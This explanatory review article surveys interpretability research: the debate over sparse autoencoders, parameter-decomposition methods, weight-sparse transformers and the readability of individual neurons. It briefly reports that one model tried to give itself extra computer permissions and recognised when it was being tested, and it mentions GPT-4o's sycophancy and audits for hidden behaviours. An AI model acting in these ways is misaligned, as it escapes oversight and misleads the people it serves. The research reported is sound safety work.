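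Researchers can use more than one method, as some readers of the article pointed out. A 2026 guide to interpretability methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic used several of them to examine one model, Claude Mythos Preview. A linear probe helped the company estimate how often the model recognised that it was being tested. An SAE helped it study cases in which the model tried to give itself extra permissions on a computer. Latents for security risks and unsafe code were active in these cases, but suppressing them made the model more aggressive, probably because it also used them when deciding that an action was too risky.

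Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders and companies to spend less on mechanistic work and to plan on the assumption that it will fail, but they don't ask researchers to stop all of it. Even if both approaches can be used, the disagreement about budgets remains.

### Potts's answer to the sceptics

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field but not its focus on SAEs. Potts disagrees with skeptics who think neural networks are too complex to understand. The paper argues that these networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists still try to understand.

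Potts gives several examples of interpretability improving AI, in response to those who say it never has. One is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. This discovery led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts's definition of interpretability is broad and includes informal analysis of how networks behave, so these successes don't show that reverse-engineering a model in detail would be useful.

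Potts concedes the most on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. To assess whether a model was safe to release, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. Potts's recommendations for the field include more theory, more practical successes, and less dependence on AI safety as its main purpose.

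*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, by the prominent sceptic Charbel-Raphaël, attacked most of the reasons for expecting interpretability to make AI safer. In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël said that progress now looked more feasible, mainly because of SAEs. So a person can see faults in SAEs and still be hopeful about the field.

### One shared tool or several?

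Concentrating on one method has advantages. Groups that use the same method can compare results, share software and build on each other's work. They also find its faults faster. Researchers documented absorption, hedging and instability within about two years, probably in part because so many of them could download the same SAEs.

Sharing also saves money. Potts estimates that the computing to train the original Gemma Scope SAEs alone would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. But Potts uses this cost to argue against SAEs, because thousands of small supervised models might cost less than one large SAE. The case for sharing is also stronger once researchers have shown that a tool works well, and in mid-2024 few people had compared SAEs with good alternatives.

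The broadest call for a wider range of methods came from Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The authors included Casper, Garriga-Alonso, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so many of them had worked on SAEs themselves. They list the weaknesses of SAEs and related methods, but they treat finding the right parts of a network as only one of the field's problems. They ask for:

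- a better theory of what a network's parts are, and methods that decompose its mechanisms as well as its activations;
- models that are easier to take apart because of how developers train them;
- better descriptions of what each part does, based on its effects as well as the inputs that activate it;
- stricter tests of whether an explanation is true;
- more automation, so that the work can keep up with large models;
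- practical uses, such as monitoring models, controlling them and predicting how they will behave in new situations;
- attention to how companies and governments will use the results.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field needs a better way of judging methods more than it needs new ones, and that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether people can act on it. Potts similarly argues that without benchmarks, a field tends to follow fashion and its most influential groups, and a newcomer with a better idea has no easy way to prove it. Olah and Adam Jermyn had argued that a young field needs freedom from fixed measures while it works out its goals, and a bad benchmark can keep researchers improving old ideas. But AxBench took a small team only a few months, so a company that trains SAEs on its largest models could test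 them against alternatives while leaving other researchers free to explore.

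## Can a model be taken apart by its weights instead of its activations?

Sharkey's group turned to weights because a model computes with its weights, and its activations are only the results. The parts a method finds in the weights should therefore be parts of the mechanism. Such a method could also distinguish the small networks for $x^2$ and $x^3$, whose activations are identical.

Parameter decomposition searches for parts of a model's weights that each do one thing, such as store a fact. It relies on the model not using all of its weights for every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may belong to many neurons in several layers, but one set of changes to the weights should still remove this fact and nothing else. Removing it should change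 the output only when the input requires the fact.

### Splitting a two-by-two matrix

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and that it only ever receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). $W$ is the sum of two simpler matrices, $P$ and $Q$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{P} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}}_{Q}$$

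| Input | Output of $W$ | From $P$ | From $Q$ | From column 1 of $W$ | From column 2 of $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |

$P$ and $Q$ each have rank one, so each responds to a single direction of the input and writes to a single direction of the output. Each input needs only one of them. Cutting $W$ into its two columns also gives two rank-one matrices that add up to $W$, but then every input needs both. $P$ and $Q$ are the better split only because of the inputs that the layer receives, so parameter decomposition still depends on data.

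Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for such a split in a whole network. Each component $P_c$ is a complete set of weights, as large as the network's own set $\theta$. Training adjusts the components to lower three losses:

$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\|^2, \qquad D\Big(f(x\mid\theta),\; f\big(x\mid \textstyle\sum_{c\in K(x)} P_c\big)\Big), \qquad \sum_{c\in K(x)}\sum_m |\lambda_{c,m}|^p$$

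The first loss makes the components add up to the original weights. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for input $x$, and keeps the top $k$ components, which form the set $K(x)$. The loss $D$ is the difference between the original output and the output of a network built from those $k$ components alone. The third loss keeps components simple. Its $\lambda$ terms are the singular values of a component's matrices, and a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value.

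Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One, from Elhage and colleagues, stores five features in two dimensions. Its mechanisms should be the five columns of its weight matrix, one per feature. APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 10% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, finds at most two parts in a matrix of this shape. In another toy network, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, and APD found a component for each function. APD also worked, though less cleanly, when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers.

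APD was too computationally demanding for anything larger. Every component uses as much memory as the network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the network's size. Users also have to choose $k$, which nobody would know in advance for a real model, and finding the right answer often took extensive tuning.

### Random ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed the method to avoid both problems. Their version, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, which need far less memory. Instead of a fixed $k$, it learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training checks the estimates by multiplying each subcomponent by

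$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $g_c$ is the estimated importance and $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalising any change in the network's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. Another loss, $\sum_c |g_c|^p$, pushes every estimate down, so an estimate should stay high only if weakening that subcomponent does damage. In the example above, the input (1, 1) gives $P$ an importance of 1 and $Q$ an importance of 0, and the output is (2, 4) however strong $Q$ is.

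Random ablations also discourage compounds like those Leask and colleagues found in large SAEs. Suppose the layer also receives the input (1, 0), which needs both $P$ and $Q$ to produce (3, 3). A method that only rewarded using few parts per input could add a third part, $R$, that writes (3, 3) by itself, and a fourth, $-R$, to keep the total correct. The new input would then need one part instead of two. But $P$ and $Q$ would now count as unimportant for this input, so random ablations would sometimes leave them partly on. With both at half strength and $-R$ absent, the output is (4.5, 4.5) instead of (3, 3), and the loss rises.

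SPD solved all of APD's toy problems with less tuning, and its parts were almost exactly the right length. It also solved some that APD had failed on, including a version with three layers. But the two methods gave different results for the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. APD had divided the matrix that carries the neurons' output into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD treated the whole matrix as one block that the network uses for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a bad choice of $k$, but they hadn't been sure beforehand which answer to expect, so even a toy network may not have an obvious set of true parts.

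The decomposition also depended on how heavily SPD penalised importance. A light penalty made several subcomponents important for the same function, while a heavy one split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function, much as APD had. Researchers could notice the second error because the reconstruction also got worse. Later work traced much of the splitting to an unstable training step and largely removed it.

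### A decomposed language model

Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the ablation of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that changes the output most. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use. It also applies an extra penalty to subcomponents that are important very often, since one rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms.

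They applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, decomposing all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, with an average of 205 important for each token. The table gives the model's loss with different subcomponents left on. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

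| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is close to the 10% that OpenAI reported for its largest SAE on GPT-4, and far below the 75% in Greenblatt's proposed bet. OpenAI's SAE replaced activations at only one layer, whereas VPD covers nearly the whole model, but the two models differ so much in size that the comparison is rough.

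VPD can decompose attention, which SAEs and transcoders have handled badly. Many language models have a "previous token head", an attention head that attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers usually study it as a unit. In this model, however, one pair of subcomponents produced attention to recent tokens across several heads. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while ablating other query subcomponents hardly affected it.

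Another example shows that a short explanation can mislead. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". The researchers found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that reproduces this prediction when all the others are off. Two of them clearly matter, since removing both from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. But the circuit failed completely when an adversary could switch other subcomponents back on. For the similar prediction after "< u", a circuit that withstood such an adversary had 162 subcomponents.

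The decomposition as a whole doesn't withstand a determined adversary either. The adversary changed the model's output moderately after 20 steps of searching, by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference (KL divergence), and by 40 after 320 steps. So some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think perfect resistance is unrealistic, because an adversary can add up the tiny interference from hundreds of unused circuits until it changes the answer. They don't know how much resistance is enough. The question matters because they hope to explain the model one input at a time and then combine the explanations, which works only if parts that are unimportant for an input don't interfere with the model's output on it.

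### Size, seeds and settings

Dictionary size is much less of a problem for VPD than for SAEs. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. In a small transcoder dictionary, 57% of latents had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times larger, a sign of splitting. The equivalent figure for VPD was 2.7%.

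VPD's results vary with the random seed. The researchers matched each part from one run to the most similar part from another and averaged the cosine similarities. For VPD, the average was about 0.5, both for the directions that subcomponents read from and for those they write to. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 when each imitated one layer and 0.61 when they could write to several. VPD scored slightly higher than transcoders that were also trained on the model's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, VPD hasn't found canonical units, even if it finds a similar number of parts in each run.

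Users also still have to decide how sparse the decomposition should be. If the importance penalty is too heavy, reconstruction collapses, and if it is too light, too many subcomponents count as important. The penalty is one of six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. The method also still needs a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has more than 500 million weights, several times as many as the model it helps to explain.

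The evidence that VPD's parts are better than other methods' parts is mixed. At the same sparsity, replacing the MLPs raised the loss less with VPD than with ordinary transcoders. When the researchers also trained the transcoders on the final output, this advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders beat VPD. But those transcoders did so partly by learning to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. Transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by about 3 when each one's input included the errors of those before it, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. This is good evidence that VPD stays closer to the original computation than the transcoders do.

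To test interpretability, the researchers asked a language model to pick out the one text in a group that didn't activate a given part. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. However, recognisable patterns of activity don't show that a part belongs to the mechanism, as with SAEs on random transformers.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a practical task, making the model turn every emoticon into the surprised face ":o". They found a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons, then changed the direction it wrote to. The edit worked but had some side effects. LoRA, the standard fine-tuning method, had fewer side effects on nearby text when trained on only 10 examples, and fewer everywhere when trained on 947. The researchers call their example cherry-picked and the edit a first attempt. Like SAEs, VPD has yet to beat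 a simple baseline when labelled examples are available.

### Models that are simple by training

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easy to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

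The researchers trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single coordinates of the residual stream or of an attention head) that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

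One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a much later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

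Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of another circuit by predicting when the model would make mistakes. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. That average should fall as a list gets longer, and the model did start leaving out the second bracket in long nested lists. Such lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a high interpretability score. However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work.

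These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Increasing sparsity at a fixed size makes them easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making them larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. Even in the small models, some neurons still served several functions, especially in harder tasks.

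To learn about existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. Each bridge has the form of an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The sparse model, at least, has to compute with these latents, but using this approach on a dense model again raises the question of whether they match the dense model's own features.

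Two projects from 2026 developed the idea of training models for simplicity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the neurons' activity sparse instead of the weights. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Its neurons scored 0.866 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. When they looked for the circuits behind 15 predictions, they typically needed about 12 neurons. Anthropic's earlier attempt at sparse activity had left neurons polysemantic, but it allowed only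 one neuron to be active at a time.

This model can also be used to test other methods, because each MLP's output is by construction a sum of eight known vectors. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder of the correct size and sparsity on one layer, the transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the SAE's. This supports Bushnaq and Chughtai's advice to use information about the computation as well as the activations. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a narrower, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each of its neurons mixed the work of about 150 sparse neurons. Superposition would produce this kind of mixing, but a model that was dense from the start, rather than trained to imitate a wider sparse one, may divide the work among its neurons differently.

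## Can individual neurons be read directly after all?

The neurons of ordinary models could be easier to read than those in Korznikov and colleagues' dense MLP, which may not be representative. If so, the case for SAEs is weaker, since researchers adopted SAEs after deciding that neurons were unreadable. Neurons would also be more convenient than SAEs because they need no extra training, introduce no reconstruction error, and don't depend on a dictionary's size or random seed.

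Early evidence that individual neurons can't be read directly looked strong. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the project found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Also in 2023, Bricken and colleagues' annotator couldn't guess what the median neuron in their small model represented. Templeton and colleagues later compared 100 random latents and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average.

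These studies focused mainly on what made a neuron active, and the OpenAI project relied on descriptions written by the language models available in 2023. Later researchers had better descriptions and newer models, and some also examined how a neuron affects the model's output.

### Two sides of a neuron

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, whose neurons are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons of older networks. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, by projecting it onto two learned directions. Its activation is

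$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\, u$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If $g$ is 4 and $u$ is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If $u$ is −2 instead, it is about −7.9. If $g$ is −4, the activation is close to zero for either value of $u$. So $g$ acts as a gate that determines whether the neuron does much at all, and $u$ determines the sign.

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed direction. A strongly negative activation $a$ pushes the stream in the opposite direction, which can have its own meaning. Researchers therefore often treat the positive and negative sides, or poles, as separate units. Treating them as one unit can make a neuron look polysemantic even when each pole responds to one thing.

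### Circuits made of neurons

In 2024 the research organisation Transluce published automated descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and a second model, fine-tuned for the purpose, tried to predict the neuron's activity from each one. Transluce kept the description that gave the best predictions.

Transluce researchers then challenged another argument for SAEs, that circuits built from latents are much smaller than circuits built from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that much of the difference came from an unfair comparison. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of an MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

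They tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" and not "do". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the gap between the model's scores for the two verbs. Then they kept only the highest-ranked neurons and set the rest to their average activations. They measured the result by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

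where each $m$ is the gap in scores with only the circuit, no neurons or all neurons running normally. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged out and 4.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. About 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1, and averaging out just those neurons removed nearly all of the effect. Part of the improvement came from a better way of estimating influence, which treats attention patterns as fixed, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do.

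Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer "Austin" and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found using a transcoder on a different model, including groups for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron's activation could usually make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

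This is good evidence that SAEs and transcoders aren't necessary for finding such a circuit. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, so most of the 257 don't appear in the explanation. Some descriptions also fit only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the neurons for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

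Many transcoder latents correspond to individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for latents whose detector and direction both closely matched those of the same neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for about half of all latent activity in the later layers, and more than half in the Gemma models.

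The copies were also the most stable latents. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, two transcoders with 32,000 latents and different seeds shared 9,800 latents, 7,600 of which were neuron features. Increasing the dictionaries to a million latents raised the number shared to only 22,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that this is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, but only about half of the 22,000 were neuron features, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

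They then measured how small changes to an MLP's input affect its output, and compared this with the same measurement on the transcoder. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone. For all the other latents together it was about 0.05. Those latents helped the transcoder to rebuild the output but contributed little to imitating the way the MLP responds to its input. (Even 0.3 is a weak match.)

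Some published findings also hold up without a transcoder. When the researchers looked for latents that track position in a line of text, as Anthropic had done in Claude, seven of the eight clearest followed a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the latents that copied Feucht and colleagues' addition neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoders still captured fine detail better than neurons did. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases and selected the latent or neuron that best detected each one. The example that activated the chosen latent most strongly contained the right phrase 76% of the time, but for neurons it almost never did. Yet the neurons scored 0.988 on average as classifiers, so a high score doesn't mean that a neuron stands for the phrase. A transcoder also found a clean latent for "red" where Gemma had used three polysemantic neurons. But Shabalin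 and Piotrowski aren't sure how much the model itself uses the extra concepts that transcoders find.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata's October 2026 essay made a much bolder claim. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an American AI startup, and helped write the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous. That paper described a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as proof that networks put unrelated things in the same neuron.

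Cammarata looked at the same images again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. The V shape therefore explains responses that "cats and cars" would not. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay two weeks later to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

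The 2020 paper's example of superposition was a different circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. The researchers had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he doesn't know of another published circuit that would serve as an example.

The other well-known problem was InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata, who blames the architecture, retrained the model with later improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Cammarata judged 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version easily interpretable.

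Cammarata tested the superposition hypothesis more directly by retraining the model at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. If networks save space by combining unrelated features, smaller networks should have more jumbled neurons. Cammarata found that their neurons were more general instead. A small model might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is good evidence about one family of image models, though it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as interpretable. It also doesn't contradict Elhage and colleagues' results, in which toy networks learned superposition from artificial data built to encourage it.

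### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, the idea that a neuron acquires new meanings by branching out from the ones it already has. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a reasonable extension of the last, though someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

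Other neurons only look polysemantic because the reader has missed something. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an example from the essay in which a neuron responded to "pr", some base64 strings and some Bengali text. When decoded, the base64 also contained "pr" words. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata's tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

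Superposition predicts that knowing one of a neuron's meanings gives an auditor almost no clue to the others, whereas recursive generalization predicts that the meanings are related and can be traced by watching the neuron develop during training. But a chain of related meanings can still connect very different things. "Do it yourself" and "iy" share a history more than a meaning, so an auditor would still have to find every branch, even if "polysemantic" is the wrong word for such a neuron.

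### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audit behind these estimates preliminary. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second estimate, for a random sample of 500 neurons from the model that OpenAI studied in 2023.

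| Estimate | Model | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A description predicts the neuron's activity well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The neuron pole has one main job | About 90% |

The two estimates for GPT-2 XL suggest that most of the change comes from the method, not from newer models being easier to read. But the estimates measure different things, so Mowshowitz is right to warn that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. A neuron can have one main meaning even if no description predicts its activity accurately.

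The 90% figure also depends on several choices. Including weaker activations usually gives a neuron more meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on red campaign hats and the people around him. The figure also depends on whether "weak" is defined by percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation, and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata thinks a single score is not very important, and added one partly because early readers of the essay wanted a rough number.

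### Predicting what a neuron will do

Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

To test how much the weak activations matter, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but if loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute, it is equivalent to losing about 44% of the compute, since $1.029^{-20} \approx 0.56$. By that estimate, an account that left out the weak activations would fail Greenblatt's 75% test even if it described all the others perfectly.

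Tigges and colleagues then traced which parts of the model activate each neuron when it is strongly active and which use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Grouping of this kind might make almost any direction look tidy, so this part of the study includes random-direction baselines, which serve the same purpose as Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs. The fewer modes neurons have compared with random directions, the stronger the evidence that neurons are special.

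The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** given a description, a language model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** the model predicted the neuron's activity token by token where the neuron was highly active. Using these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
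- **Synthesis:** agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest, because even a vague description can score well against random text, as it can for SAE latents. The simulation test is stricter because it requires predicting the right activation strength on each token. However, its 73% is a share of the repairable damage, so if 80% of the damage were repairable, the simulation would have repaired about 58% of the total. The synthesis test is useful because a description that only summarised known examples would be a poor guide to writing more extreme ones.

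### What neurons write

Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, used a tool called the J-lens to read each neuron's direction as words.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". It has this effect only when its activation is negative, so someone who looked only at its positive activations would miss it. Transluce's description, which is based on when the neuron is active, also doesn't mention the name.

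In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were more spread out, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

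The 1% figure describes what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. The same neuron might contribute something else when its activation has the opposite sign. A neuron can also respond to many unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. The result is most useful for finding out how a neuron is affecting the output at a given moment.

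The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and outputs usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also fallen short of such classifiers. In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods without needing any training.

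Neurons may have a clearer advantage when researchers compare two versions of a model. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but leaves it in the same place, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning without training a dictionary on both versions. Shone and Dunlap used this to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models fine-tuned to have them. They also examined models that were supposed to have unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

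### Does this rule out superposition?

Readable neurons would weaken the original argument for superposition, but they wouldn't refute the hypothesis. Superposition and polysemanticity are distinct, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. Bricken and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, using an example in which the loss is lower when a neuron responds to two contexts instead of one.

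Individual MLP neurons could each have a clear meaning while the residual stream is in superposition. An MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, and every neuron in every layer writes to that same stream. If each neuron has its own meaning, the stream has to carry many more meanings than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, unless most of those meanings are combinations of a much smaller set. Neither the residual stream nor attention has neurons of its own to read, and many of the best-known SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, were trained on the residual stream.

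Some concepts may also be represented by groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes a method that splits an MLP's activations into such groups. The groups were about as interpretable as SAE latents and better for steering. Models seemed to combine neurons to form more specific concepts, which would explain why larger SAEs split general latents into narrow ones. This would also fit Shabalin and Piotrowski's example of "red", which Gemma represented with several neurons at once.

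### Loose definitions and missing combinations

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. With enough imagination, people can find something in common between almost any two things.

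Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see two meanings where there is one. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction becomes more active when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it has two meanings. We can partly judge whether a description is too loose by how well it predicts new cases, and on this point Goodfire's companion paper is stronger evidence than the essay.

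The dispute is also partly about terminology. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assume that polysemantic neurons are widespread, and use several cooperating AI agents to describe a neuron's different meanings. Tigges and colleagues say that neurons are interpretable, but also divide some of them into modes.

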